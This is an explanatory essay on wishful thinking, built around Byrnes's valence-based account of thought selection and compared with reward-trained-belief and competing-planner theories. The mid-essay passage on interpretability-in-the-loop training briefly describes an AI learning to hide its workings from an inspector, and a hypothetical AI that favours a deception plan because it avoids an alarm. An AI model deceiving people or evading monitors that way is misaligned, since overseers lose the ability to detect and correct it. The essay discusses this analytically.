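# Valence-guided thought selection and wishful thinking

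## Wishful thinking and the basics of learning from reward

Wishful thinking is believing something, or believing it more firmly, because one wants it to be true. For example, a woman receives a letter from the tax office that may be a bill. She could open it and find out in ten seconds, but she puts it in a drawer unopened, and by the end of the week she has begun to think it is probably just a leaflet about filing dates.

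People would not live long if their brains formed whatever beliefs they found pleasant. Steven Byrnes studies the brain's learning algorithms with an eye to the safety of future AI. *Valence & Beliefs*, the third post in his series on valence, points out that a person whose beliefs followed her wishes would open her wallet all day, expecting each time to find it full of cash. Nobody does this, so something must keep beliefs in line with what the senses report, even when the news is bad. Yet wishful thinking still happens, as with the letter in the drawer and the leaflet theory. Byrnes proposes that the brain keeps or drops each thought according to a signal of how appealing it is, which he calls valence, and that wishful thinking is a by-product. Others explain it differently, and most of the dispute depends on a few ideas about how a learner learns from reward and from prediction.

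### What counts as wishful thinking

The woman who puts the letter in a drawer may be quite sure that it is a bill and simply dread reading it, which is avoidance rather than wishful thinking. Scott Alexander (2022), in *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning*, describes people who are fairly sure they are behind on their taxes and dread opening their budgeting program to check, while their finances get worse. (He credits Roko Mijic with the name for this, an "ugh field".) Dread has changed their behaviour, but their belief may be accurate. Wishful thinking starts only when the woman becomes more confident that the letter is a leaflet because a bill would be unwelcome. If she thinks so because the last four letters were leaflets, she is generalising from experience, and the conclusion suits her only by luck.

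The two cases can look identical from the outside, which has long been a problem for psychologists studying the subject. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, recounts how critics in the 1970s explained all the experiments on self-serving beliefs without any appeal to motive. They argued that people drew flattering conclusions because those conclusions seemed more plausible, given what they already believed. Kunda replied by proposing a mechanism. A person who wants to reach a certain conclusion, she argued, searches memory for facts and rules that would support it, builds a case that might persuade a neutral observer, and does not notice that the search was biased. People can therefore believe what they want only as far as they can justify it. The woman can persuade herself today that it is a leaflet, but she probably could not with a debt collector at the door.

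Motivated reasoning is the broader tendency for any wish, hopeful or not, to bias how a person gathers and weighs evidence. Suppose the woman has told everyone for years that the tax office persecutes her. She may then settle on "bill" too quickly because it fits the story, even though she doesn't want a bill. The economists Augias and Barreto (2022) draw a similar line in *Persuading a Wishful Thinker*. They distinguish wishful thinking by its motive, the pleasure or dread of anticipating an outcome, whereas motivated reasoning also includes motives such as avoiding inconsistency or belonging to a group. Kunda's usage differs a little. She also counts the wish to be accurate as a motive for reasoning, and she leaves out most studies of which information people choose to look at, so her review would largely exclude the sealed envelope. That omission matters here because choosing not to look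 is a large part of what the rival explanations are about.

Fantasy is imagining a pleasant event without believing that it is happening or will happen. The woman may stand at the sink and imagine finding a refund in the envelope and spending it on a week in Lisbon, while expecting a bill. William James drew this distinction in 1890: "Everyone knows the difference between imagining a thing and believing in its existence". *Future thought and behaviour change* (Oettingen, 2012) builds on James by distinguishing free thoughts about the future, which come to mind however unlikely the event, from expectations, which are judgements of likelihood.

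A person can keep a thought in mind, and even enjoy it, without believing it, and enjoyment and belief predict different behaviour. In *The Motivating Function of Thinking About the Future*, Oettingen and Mayer (2002) followed graduates looking for a job, students with a crush on a peer, undergraduates facing an exam and patients undergoing hip replacement. Judging a good outcome likely was associated with more effort and better results later on, whereas enjoying mental images of it was associated with less effort and worse results. These correlations don't show that daydreaming caused the worse results, but a single mental state could hardly predict both patterns.

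### Reward and value

The remaining terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies how a learner can discover what to do by trial and error. Reward is a single number at each moment, high for good events and negative for bad ones, from which the learner learns what is good. An engineer writes the rule that produces a machine's reward, while innate circuits largely set the reward in brains. In *Introduction*, the opening post of his series, Byrnes gives pain and eating when hungry as examples of what those circuits respond to.

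Nothing painful happens when the letter lands on the doormat. The envelope is unpleasant because of what tends to come after it, and to capture that a learner needs a value function, which is a learned prediction of future reward from the present state. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, defines it as the expected sum of all later rewards, with distant ones counting for less:

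$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots \mid s_0 = s\right]$$

Here $s$ is the state the learner is in, $r_0, r_1, r_2$ and so on are the rewards it gets at each step from then on, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over everything that might happen if the learner keeps behaving as it does now. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At 0 only the next reward counts, and at 1 a reward in ten years counts as much as one today.

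Nobody hands the learner this average, so it has to start with a guess and correct it. The standard rule is temporal-difference learning:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\right]$$

The arrow means "replace the left side with the right". $V(s)$ is the learner's current estimate for the state it has just left, $V(s')$ is its estimate for $s'$, the state it has moved to, and $r$ is the reward it received on the way. The learning rate $\alpha$, also between 0 and 1, sets how far one experience moves the estimate. The part in brackets is the reward prediction error, the gap between the reward received or newly expected and the reward predicted before. A positive error means things are going better than predicted.

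As an example with made-up numbers, let $s$ be holding the sealed envelope, which the woman's brain scores at −2, a mild dread. She opens it and finds a bill. The sting of reading the amount is a reward of −1, and the new state, owing the money, has a value of −8. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the error is −1 + 0.9 × (−8) − (−2) = −6.2. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the new value of the sealed envelope is −2 + 0.1 × (−6.2) = −2.62, so the next one will be a little more unwelcome. The update changes the envelope's value but not her beliefs about what such envelopes contain, which don't enter the calculation.

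The rule can also correct a prediction before the outcome is known. Sutton and Barto, in *Temporal-Difference Learning*, a chapter of the field's standard textbook, illustrate this with a driver who predicts the minutes left until home instead of reward. Leaving the highway, he thinks he has 15 minutes to go. Ten minutes later he is stuck behind a slow truck and now expects another 10, so the 15 should have been 20. With a learning rate of one half, he can raise it to 17.5 while still behind the truck. A learner that waited for the outcome could correct the prediction only after getting home and finding that the drive from the highway took 23 minutes. Because one prediction can correct another in this way, dread can attach to an envelope long before any money leaves the account.

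Neuroscientists took an interest in this rule because brief changes in the activity of midbrain dopamine neurons look a great deal like the part in brackets, the reward prediction error. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* (2025) treats these changes as a teaching signal that updates value. In *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, Dudhabhate and Costa (2026) rank the prediction error hypothesis among the most influential ideas in neuroscience, though not without controversy. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) recorded dopamine release in rats during a task that included learning to predict cues with no value of their own. Release tracked errors in predicting those neutral cues as well as errors in predicting reward. So dopamine is probably not a pure reward signal,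 and the brain may not keep learning what is good separate from learning what is true, even though the two are different computations.

### Prediction and planning

The world-model is the learned system that predicts what will happen, so it holds the beliefs. It improves by predictive learning, which corrects its predictions using what the senses then report, whether or not the result is welcome. In Byrnes's example, a child who expects a toy ball to bounce and sees that it doesn't will not expect it to bounce next time, however much she wanted it to.

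In its simplest form, the correction looks like the value update without the reward. Suppose the woman gives a probability of 0.3 that an envelope of this kind holds a bill. She opens it and finds one, which counts as 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, her new probability is 0.3 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.37. Her disappointment isn't part of the calculation. If it lowered the probability, every painful bill would make her slightly worse at recognising bills. But the correction happens only if she opens the envelope. While it stays in the drawer, her probability stays at 0.3 or drifts with whatever else she reads and remembers.

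Planning with a model means trying out actions in imagination: predict where each would lead, judge how good that would be, and compare. Researchers call a learner that does this model-based, and Byrnes holds that the human brain is one. The worth of an action $a$ in state $s$ is then

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s')$$

where $R(s,a)$ is the reward to expect straight away and $p(s' \mid s,a)$ is the world-model's probability that the action leads to state $s'$. Put the child back in the toy shop. The probabilities tell her which balls bounce, the values tell her how much she wants one that does, and she buys a different ball. This works only while the two stay out of each other's way. If wanting a bouncy ball raised the probability that this ball would bounce, she would go home with the dud again. Wishful thinking, in this notation, is a $p$ that is higher because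 the corresponding $V$ is high, and the rival explanations differ mostly over how $V$ gets at $p$, if it does so directly at all.

The formula grades actions, but something has to come up with them. Many reinforcement learning systems have an actor, which selects actions, and a critic, which grades them. The critic is another name for the learned value function. *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025) describes the usual loop, in which the critic feeds the prediction error back to the actor, and the actor uses it to choose better next time. An actor that opened the letter and got −6.2 for it would be less inclined to open the next one, at least until the penalties for late payment began to reverse this. Byrnes thinks that the brain has an actor and a critic too, but that its actor proposes whole thoughts, such as a plan or a guess about the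 world. According to him, these thoughts come from the world-model, which is why he also calls it the Thought Generator. A critic of this kind can make a thought stay, but whether the person believes that thought is a further question.

### The explanations on offer

Byrnes thinks the brain keeps thoughts with positive valence and drops the others, so wishes steer attention and action, which determine what the world-model learns from. Alexander guesses that reward trains some beliefs directly, because the brain handles novel matters such as taxes partly with machinery meant for learning behaviour. *Why Motivated Reasoning?*, an essay from the online rationalist community, proposes competing planners, in which a short-sighted one seeks to feel good now and finds excuses that get past a longer-sighted one. It also disputes what it calls the standard story, that people deceive themselves because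 this helps them persuade others. Augias and Barreto propose that people hold beliefs partly for comfort, weighing the pleasure of anticipation against the psychological discomfort of departing from the evidence. If the brain plans by prediction, assuming the desired outcome and inferring what would lead there, then hoping and forecasting share one calculation. In that case "all thinking is wishful thinking", a line from the neuroscientist Karl Friston and colleagues quoted in *Friston, Free Energy, and Psychoanalytic Psychotherapy* (2024), has a literal sense.

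## Byrnes's view: thoughts are kept or dropped by their valence

Byrnes claims that a brain signal called valence determines whether the brain keeps or discards a thought. For example, someone in a stuffy room might think, "I could open the window right now." If the valence is positive, the thought stays and can lead to further thoughts and actions, such as getting up to open the window. If it is negative, the brain discards the thought and searches, partly at random, for another, so she stays put. Byrnes applies this rule to thoughts of every kind, including guesses about what is in an envelope.

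### Step by step

Take the woman with the letter from the tax office, on the evening it arrives. On Byrnes's account the following happens.

1. Her world-model produces a thought: "I'll open this now." It can't produce just any thought, because her senses and her knowledge constrain it. While she is looking at the envelope she cannot think that she sees an empty doormat. She can imagine an empty doormat, but that is a different thought.
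2. A bank of learned predictors grades the thought. Byrnes thinks there may be hundreds of them, each of which has learned to forecast one signal, such as tears or a rise in stress hormones. The most important one forecasts valence. It is the value function, or critic, and he calls its output the valence guess.
3. Innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem issue the actual valence. They have no information of their own about tax letters, so here they adopt the guess. In other cases they overrule it, for instance when she stubs her toe.
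4. The valence of opening the letter is negative, so her brain drops the thought and the world-model offers another: "I'll put it in the drawer and make tea." The valence of this one is positive, so it stays and gets stronger, and her hand moves to the drawer.
5. The valence guess learns. If one thought regularly leads to another, the guess for the earlier thought moves towards the valence of the later one, roughly as in temporal-difference learning. Over time the brain also stops producing the thoughts that it keeps dropping. After enough tax letters, opening one may hardly occur to her.

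In *Introduction*, Byrnes compares the rule to the way a bacterium finds food. A bacterium cannot see where the food is, so it swims straight ahead while things are going well and turns in a random new direction when they are not, which on average takes it somewhere good. He suspects that the human signal descends directly from a similar one in worm-like ancestors 600 million years ago. This is a guess, but his account doesn't depend on it. The comparison shows that the brain only has to judge the thought it has now, without comparing all its options. The drawback is that it never judges a thought that doesn't come up.

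Valence belongs to thoughts rather than activities, so different thoughts about the same activity can have different valences. A person finds going to the gym appealing when she thinks of it as keeping a New Year's resolution, and unappealing when she thinks of a loud, cold, smelly room. Byrnes says this is what people usually mean by mixed feelings.

He also says it should feel almost like a tautology that people do a thing exactly when the thought of it has positive valence. If a man goes to the dentist, something about the idea must have motivated him, even if it was only getting it over with. Examples of people doing things they dread therefore can't refute the rule. The underlying claim, that the brain has a single signal that determines which thoughts stay, could be false. Byrnes accepts that a reader may deny that this signal exists, and only experiments on how brains select thoughts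 could settle the question.

### Valence is not pleasure

Someone sitting downstairs feels cold, thinks of fetching a sweater and goes up to get it. She doesn't enjoy climbing the stairs, but the thought has positive valence and motivates her all the way up. Byrnes explains that she is thinking "I'm getting a sweater" rather than "I'm walking up the stairs", so the thought includes the warmth she expects. A thought can also have negative valence without being unpleasant. A student halfway through an equation considers subtracting 3 from both sides, sees that it won't help, and tries something else. She dropped the thought, so its valence was negative, but it was just a bad plan and didn't hurt.

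Pleasure, in his analysis, goes with a lasting state. People call a state pleasurable when they like the thought of staying in it and, once out of it, the thought of getting back. He thinks that the brain carries valence and pleasure as different signals in different places, and that they feel different as well. So a thinker whose valence picks her thoughts doesn't simply think whatever feels nicest. She will spend an evening on her accounts if the idea of having finished them appeals to her enough. (Why pleasant fantasies don't take over all the same is a harder question.)

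Byrnes also distinguishes real valence from imagined valence. When the woman pictures opening a bill, her world-model includes how bad she would feel, because it has learned to predict valence just as it predicts sights and sounds. The real valence is the signal that her current thought triggers, and only this signal can make her drop the thought. The two can differ greatly. For example, a man who says he would be incredibly angry in some situation may be only slightly flushed as he says it. So people can keep imagining something dreadful if something about doing so appeals to them now, as when a novelist plans a murder scene.

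### Adding up the parts

Thoughts have parts, and in *Valence & Normativity* (2023), the second post of the series, Byrnes proposes that the valence of a thought is roughly the sum of the valences of its parts. His example is imagining a teddy bear on your bed. Its valence would be a weighted average of what your brain has learned about that particular bear, teddy bears in general, things on your bed, fuzzy things and so on:

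$$v(\text{thought}) \approx \sum_i w_i\, v_i$$

Here $v_i$ is the learned valence of part $i$, and $w_i$ is its weight, which depends on how the person is thinking and what she is paying attention to. The table applies this, with invented numbers, to the woman's thought of opening the letter.

| Part of the thought | Valence | Weight when she dwells on the bill | Weight when she dwells on knowing |
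|---|---|---|---|
| A large bill | −6 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Knowing where she stands | +2 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Tea afterwards | +1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Weighted sum | | −2.2 | +0.3 |

She drops the thought in one case and opens the letter in the other, although the action she considers, the envelope and her expectation of a bill are the same in both.

The sum has some obvious exceptions. A person who hates a rival enjoys the thought of the rival's defeat, though the rival is part of that thought. Similarly, people who can't bear X are usually cheered by "X is about to end" or "X is false". Byrnes rewrote this passage in June 2026. He now says that only the valence guess is a sum, and that his main exceptions arise when innate drives, such as social ones, override the guess. He suggests that a person who plans to avoid traffic mostly pictures a clear road. In other cases, people may switch between thinking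 of the bad thing and thinking that it won't happen, and feel relief each time. He says he isn't sure of the details.

The details matter for wishful thinking because the thought "it isn't a bill" includes the concept of a bill. If the plain sum held, the woman should drop that thought like every other thought about bills. Only relief could make it appealing, and the formula doesn't account for relief.

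### Separate learning for beliefs and desires

So far the woman has kept some thoughts and dropped others, but this hasn't made her believe anything false. Valence plays no part in predictive learning, so people don't keep expecting their wallets to be full of cash just because they would like them to be.

Byrnes restated the point in February 2026 in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, an essay about giving AI systems rewards that depend on what an inspection of their internal workings finds. Many people consider this a very bad idea, since the system may learn to hide its workings from the inspector. Byrnes thinks that brains do something similar, for example in compassion. People feel bad when they believe that a friend is suffering, even if the friend is far away, so the reward depends on a belief. If reward also updated beliefs, the brain could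 easily avoid the bad feeling by no longer believing that the friend is in trouble.

He argues that brains avoid the direct form of this trap because they store beliefs and desires in different parts and update them in different ways. In his toy model, desire is a function that takes in a thought from the world-model and returns a score, like the weighted sum above. Reward corrects the scoring, and predictive learning corrects the world-model. After a month of bad news about her friend, a woman may therefore have learned to dread the phone, but she won't have come to believe that he is well. Byrnes considers it common sense that people can want something without expecting it, or the reverse. This separation of beliefs and desires conflicts with Alexander's guess that reward directly trains some beliefs.

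On 13 February Byrnes added the qualification that although reward cannot directly create a thought the world-model doesn't already allow, it can favour one that turns up by chance. He imagines an AI with two plans for deceiving people, one of which sets off an alarm and so loses it reward. If the AI happens to hit on the other plan, it will use that plan more often in future. Something similar could happen with two ways of seeing an envelope. Suppose the woman's experience leaves both "bill" and "leaflet" open. The leaflet thought is more appealing, so it comes back more often, but that doesn't mean she believes it more. Byrnes needs an indirect route to explain how thinking it more often could lead her to believe it more.

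Byrnes thinks the world-model also receives a copy of the valence signal as a kind of sensation, much as it receives hunger, and uses it to sort things into categories. A person who likes religion and dislikes Scientology is likely to say that Scientology isn't really a religion. Someone who likes Amazon will probably give lower odds that the company is breaking antitrust law than someone who dislikes it. Psychologists call this the halo effect, and Byrnes doesn't think it is always a mistake, since good qualities tend to go together. For example, a company that makes great mufflers probably makes good tires.

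The halo effect differs from wishful thinking, though the two are easy to confuse. The Amazon admirer treats her liking for the company as evidence about it, and she would do so even if she had nothing to gain from its innocence. A shareholder might dislike the company but badly need it to win in court. The halo effect would push him toward believing it is guilty, and wishful thinking toward believing it is innocent. If he becomes confident that it is innocent, the halo effect can't be the reason.

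### The loophole

Valence affects beliefs indirectly by influencing which data the world-model learns from. It governs voluntary attention and action, which determine what a person looks at, what she reads, whom she talks to and which memories she dwells on. The world-model can learn correctly from every item and still end up wrong because the selection of items is skewed.

In *Valence & Beliefs*, Byrnes imagines wanting to sincerely believe that socialists tend to be violent. He can't do this by will alone, but he can search the internet for stories about violent socialists, read the top fifty, and avoid thinking too hard about what he is doing. Predictive learning will then give him a strong and sincere belief. He adds that readers who suspect they could do it by will alone are probably calling to mind very weak evidence, such as a dim memory of hearing someone say so. Kunda's finding that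 people can believe what they want only as far as they can justify it fits this account, because the world-model needs some evidence to learn from, however poor.

Few people deceive themselves this deliberately, and Byrnes's account doesn't require it. Suppose a man believes X and finds the idea of himself doubting X unappealing, because his friends might think less of him, or because he would have to rethink many other opinions or admit he had been wrong for years. He has learned from experience that reading a good argument against X and trying to follow it sometimes ends in doubt. So when he thinks of reading one, the thought includes the possible doubt, which lowers the thought's valence, and he reads something else. He may sincerely wish he were the kind of person who reads the other side, but that wish is a separate thought with its own valence, and it only helps if it is in his head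 at the right moment.

Byrnes explains confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, in the same way. Seth Herd's *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* (2026) gives a very similar description. Herd, who studied the brain basis of cognitive biases for a US intelligence research programme from 2011 to 2014, holds that the mind avoids unwelcome conclusions before consciously confronting them, because even a brief thought is enough for it to predict the embarrassment and extra work ahead. He recommends Byrnes's series as a perfect account of the psychology, though his endorsement isn't fully independent, because Byrnes thanks him for comments on the drafts. Herd has also come to give more weight to causes of confirmation bias other than motive, such as people's tendency to notice whatever is already on their minds.

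### The coconut and the widget

A person who wants to open a coconut but doesn't know how will start to brainstorm. Byrnes describes this as holding on to the end of a plan, "and then the coconut will be open", while the brain searches for beginnings that would make the whole story plausible. She might think of a hammer, a drill, or the edge of the kitchen step. Her world-model predicts whether each would work, and most ideas fail. She keeps trying because each of these thoughts includes the open coconut, which raises the thought's valence under the additive rule.

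Now suppose that a designer tries to work out how his own widget might fail. He searches in the same way, but the ending he has to keep in mind is "and then the widget will fail". Failure would be embarrassing and would mean a lot of work, so this ending lowers the valence of every thought that contains it. He will probably avoid starting, and if he does start, he will stop at the first excuse. With invented numbers, suppose searching for ideas is slightly tedious, at −1 per thought. An open coconut worth +3 raises each thought to +2, while a failed widget worth −3 lowers it to −4.

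If the designer had imagined a hinge snapping in cold weather, he would have used his world-model to judge that scenario accurately. He imagined hardly any such failures, so he is more confident in the widget than he should be. This is wishful thinking, even though he never mistook a wish for a fact.

Byrnes thinks this is why companies use red teams, groups whose job is to find the flaws in a plan. Red team members often didn't make the plan themselves, and their role makes them want it to fail, so thoughts about its flaws have positive valence for them. Someone without a red team can sometimes reframe an unpleasant thought as an appealing one. A general who can't bear to think about losing the war can think about beating the enemy instead, and brainstorm ways to do it.

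The rule has another consequence that Byrnes doesn't discuss. When the designer meets an argument that the widget is unsafe, he could ignore it, but he could equally look for flaws in it, because the conclusion that the argument is wrong is very appealing to him. Either response would leave him too confident. The account therefore explains both people who ignore their critics and people who answer them at length, but it doesn't predict which a given designer will do.

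What people want isn't always obvious. A small child told to pick something up by herself may make a show of being unable to, because she wants to prove the request unreasonable. Her motivated reasoning still follows her wish, which is to fail. Similarly, a designer who secretly wanted a widget project cancelled would easily find faults in the widget.

### Ten pieces of evidence

A small calculation shows how far selection can move a belief even when every update is correct. Suppose ten pieces of evidence bear on whether the widget will work, five for and five against, and each shifts the odds by a factor of two. The designer starts at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1. If he considered all ten, the five doublings and five halvings would cancel and he would stay at 50%.

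Instead he considers 90% of the welcome pieces and 30% of the unwelcome ones. On average that is 4.5 welcome pieces and 1.5 unwelcome ones, a surplus of three. His odds become 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 to 1, and his belief rises from 50% to 8/9, or about 89%. (Chance affects which pieces he considers, and averaging the final belief over all the possibilities gives 86%.) He gives each piece he considers the correct weight, so someone checking those steps would find no mistake.

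The 90% and 30% are invented, and real preferences are probably milder. Herd cites a 2009 meta-analysis by Hart and colleagues in which people chose agreeable over disagreeable information at odds of about 1.92 to 1. If the designer still considers six pieces, but in that ratio, about 3.9 are welcome and 2.1 unwelcome. His belief then rises to 79%, which is still far too high.

He could correct the error by allowing for his own selection. If he knew the rates at which he considers welcome and unwelcome evidence, he could divide by them to get 4.5 / 0.9 = 5 welcome pieces and 1.5 / 0.3 = 5 unwelcome ones, a tie. He could also consider the four pieces he skipped. On average, 0.5 of those are welcome and 3.5 are unwelcome, and this surplus of three against the widget brings his odds from 8 to 1 back to 1 to 1.

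The essay *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* contains a neat case of the same problem with another person doing the selecting. A coin is equally likely to be one that lands heads two times in three or one that lands heads one time in three. Each head therefore doubles the odds that it is the heads-heavy coin, and each tail halves them. Someone flips it ten times and says that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. The right conclusion could be almost anything, depending on how she chose which flips to report:

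- If she picked three flips before looking at any results, three heads make the odds 8 to 1, so the probability that the coin is heads-heavy is 89%.
- If she reports every head and never mentions tails, the other seven flips were tails. The odds are 1 to 16, or about 6%.
- If she names three heads at random whenever there are at least three, she has revealed very little, because even a tails-heavy coin gives three or more heads 70% of the time. The probability is about 59%.

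In all three cases she has reported the same three true facts. The designer's attention similarly selects which facts he notices, and he rarely knows what rule it follows. The essay also warns against dismissing whatever one dislikes on the grounds that somebody filtered it. A designer who discounts the bad reports because his critics selected them, but not the good reports he selected himself, ends up worse off than before.

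People often fail to correct for how their evidence was selected, even when the problem is fairly simple. In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) ran experiments on how people form beliefs from a selected sample. A substantial fraction relied on what they saw and ignored what was missing. In Enke's 2017 draft of the study, some participants corrected fully for the selection, while many stated exactly the beliefs that complete neglect would produce. Enke had in mind selection by news media and social networks. People who miss that kind of selection seem unlikely to do better when their own attention does the selecting, though the experiments don't show this directly.

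### Habits that help

Correcting the odds for wishful thinking afterwards requires knowing how often one overlooks unwelcome evidence, which hardly anyone does. Byrnes's remedies change the valence of looking for that evidence, so that people consider it.

One approach is to make being wrong less unpleasant. Byrnes recommends keeping one's identity small, so that fewer opinions feel like part of oneself, and leaving a line of retreat, which means working out beforehand how one would cope if the unwelcome thing were true. The other approach is to make checking more appealing. A person can come to take pride in thoughts such as "I'm the kind of person who always brainstorms why my plans might fail", especially if she spends time with people who admire that habit. Byrnes thinks people already have a motive that can support this pride, because nearly everyone likes to think their beliefs are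 accurate.

In the widget example, each thought about failure had a valence of −4, of which −3 came from the dread of failing. If the designer halves the dread and gets +3 from pride in checking, each thought has a valence of −1 − 1.5 + 3 = +0.5. He will then keep looking for faults, though without much enthusiasm.

In many parts of life, experience teaches people to check the facts, so nobody needs advice to do it. Most people don't deceive themselves about whether they have packed an umbrella, because a person who gets this wrong gets wet, and reinforcement learning has plenty of chances to reward checking. Motivated reasoning is much more common in politics, where a false belief usually does the believer no direct harm. The tax letter falls in between. Ignoring it brings a real penalty, but only months later, after she has put off opening the letter many times and felt better each time.

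Byrnes cites no experiments for these remedies, which he derives from the model. The umbrella contrast is suggestive, but umbrellas and politics differ in other ways. A glance into the bag settles the question of the umbrella, whereas no glance settles whether a minimum wage costs jobs, so the political question leaves far more room for choosing among pieces of evidence. Quick feedback and clear evidence usually come together, and the example can't tell which of them does the work. (Byrnes expects that a sufficiently smart AI with the same design would pick up habits of this kind for itself.)

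### Why people worry

Byrnes gives a counterexample to his own claim that an appealing ending powers the search. A parent whose child has missed curfew imagines that the child has had an accident, been arrested or died, and the parent hates all of these endings. If the claim held here as it does in the coconut example, the parent would have to secretly want the child to be in danger. Byrnes allows that this may happen in rare cases, for instance when the parent argued against letting the child go out and would like to be proved right, but he doesn't believe it in general.

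Byrnes uses involuntary attention to explain why some unpleasant thoughts persist. He counts attention as voluntary when the valence-driven system directs it, even if it follows an urge that the person would rather not have. Involuntary attention has a different source, such as a bad itch on the arm. He thinks the itch signal travels from the nerves to the brainstem, which pulls attention to the arm without any help from reward learning. The itch then limits which thoughts can arise. The brain drops the thought of the itch because its valence is negative, looks for a replacement, and comes up with another thought about the itch or the same one again. He thinks anxiety works the same way, because nearly every thought that can arise is about the anxious feeling and whatever seems to be causing it.

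In April 2026 he refined this by comparing anxiety to the orienting reflex, which turns a person's head towards an unexpected loud noise. An anxious person's attention keeps jumping back to the feeling of anxiety, perhaps several times a second when the anxiety is intense. Each jump comes with a burst of negative valence, displeasure and bodily arousal.

Worry, like wishing, changes what the world-model learns from, but in the opposite direction. If the ten pieces of evidence concern whether the child is safe, and the parent considers 30% of the reassuring ones and 90% of the alarming ones, the parent's belief that the child is safe falls from 50% to about 11%. Worry can be useful, since an anxious designer will find faults that a happy one misses. Byrnes thinks this works for some people, though he doesn't recommend it.

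The exception needs limits, because if every lingering unwelcome thought counted as involuntary, none could be evidence against the keep-or-drop rule. Itches and acute anxiety cause little trouble, since an observer can check separately for their bodily signs. Calm pessimists are harder to explain. A man who expects his business to fail, and says so without any sign of distress, is dwelling on an unwelcome thought with no anxiety holding his attention on it. Byrnes would have to say that something about the thought appeals to the man, perhaps that he will never be caught by surprise.

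## Other explanations: reward that trains beliefs, competing planners and persuasion

Byrnes's account works only if reward doesn't correct beliefs directly. He had already argued for this in his June 2021 essay *Reward Is Not Enough*, with a thought experiment about a man called Ned.

### Ned and the spider

In one thought experiment, a god redesigns the human brain around a single learning rule. Whenever something really bad happens, the rule adjusts connections all over the brain to make it less likely in similar situations. Engineers train neural networks in much the same way, working backwards from an error to every connection that contributed to it. The god tries the design on Ned, who goes camping in the outback. Ned wakes to a scuttling sound, opens his eyes and sees a huge spider running towards him.

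The rule now makes camping in the outback less appealing to Ned, as the god wanted. It also makes him less likely to open his eyes when he hears scuttling, and makes his visual system less likely to classify a moving black shape as a spider.

An example with invented numbers shows why this effect is unavoidable under the rule. Suppose Ned gets a fright only if he goes camping (probability 0.5), opens his eyes at the noise (0.9) and recognises the spider (0.95). The chance of a fright is the product, about 0.43. The rule lowers each probability in proportion to its influence on the product, which is 0.855 for camping, 0.475 for opening his eyes and 0.45 for recognition. If it lowers each probability by a tenth of its influence, the chance of a fright drops to 0.32. Almost a third of this improvement comes from Ned being less likely to open his eyes or recognise the spider, which doesn't change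 the number of spiders.

Byrnes credits the solution to Abram Demski, who works on the theory of rational agents. Demski's *The Credit Assignment Problem* (2019) is about how a learner turns feedback into improvements when many of its parts contributed to the result. Learning to predict is easier than learning to act, because the outcome shows how to correct a prediction, but a bad outcome doesn't show which of the learner's many actions caused it or what a different action would have led to. Demski conjectures that a learner therefore has to learn to predict first, and then use its predictions of value to train its choices. This gives it an epistemic system, which holds its beliefs, and an instrumental system, which makes its choices. Reward must not train the epistemic system, or the instrumental system will learn from distorted predictions.

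Demski finds this unsatisfying because no mind can predict everything, so it has to decide what is worth predicting and how much effort to spend on it. Those are practical decisions, and a strict wall would keep practical concerns out. Letting them in is risky, though, as happened with classifier systems, an AI design that John Holland began to study in the 1970s. Small rules in these systems gave one another credit for useful work, and some built up a lot of credit by triggering useful rules while contributing nothing themselves.

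According to Byrnes, the brain solves this problem by training its parts on different signals. Low-level sensory processing learns only by prediction. The brainstem and hypothalamus, which calculate the reward, hardly learn at all, because otherwise they could learn to inflate it. He makes a similar argument about how young birds learn to sing. The circuits that control the voice should get more reward when the song sounds better. But a bird that sings badly needs more practice, so whichever circuits choose between practising and foraging should get more reward for practising when the song is bad. A single reward signal can't do both, and he cites songbird research as showing that birds evolved two.

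### Beliefs that reward can partly train

Scott Alexander's February 2022 proposal starts from nearly the same thought experiment, with a lion instead of the spider. Seeing a lion is unpleasant, so a visual cortex that learned from reward would learn not to see lions. He concludes that brains have behavioural regions, which reward improves, and epistemic regions, which reward would make worse.

He then argues that the boundary is fuzzy. If you notice a big yellowish blob in the corner of your eye, turning your head to check is a behaviour, so reward can train it, but it is also how you find out whether there is a lion. Most people would turn their heads, but many of them can't bring themselves to check whether they are behind on their taxes. Alexander speculates in *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning* that taxes are so evolutionarily new that the brain handles them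 with a mix of circuits that reward can and can't train. The trainable share can't be 100%, or people could train themselves to stay certain that they weren't behind even after a letter from the tax office, but he thinks 5% might be enough to teach them not to check.

Alexander doesn't say what a share of 5% would mean, but a simple version is easy to build from the update for the woman's belief about envelopes. Suppose every letter she gets is a bill and she opens them all. Predictive learning pulls her probability of a bill towards 1. The trainable circuits, which learn that expecting a bill comes before distress, pull it towards 0. With weights of 0.95 and 0.05, and a learning rate of 0.1, the update is

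$$p \leftarrow p + 0.1\,\big[\,0.95 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 0 - p\,\big]$$

and her probability settles at 0.95. With a fully trainable belief it would settle at 0, however many bills she had read. So a 5% share does little damage while she keeps opening her letters. The greater harm comes from the trainable behaviours, such as choosing which sources to check. Alexander also puts some more inward steps on the list, such as how far to revise an opinion on each unwelcome fact and whether to make excuses for it. Those steps are where he departs from Byrnes, who lets valence choose the evidence but leaves the revising to predictive learning.

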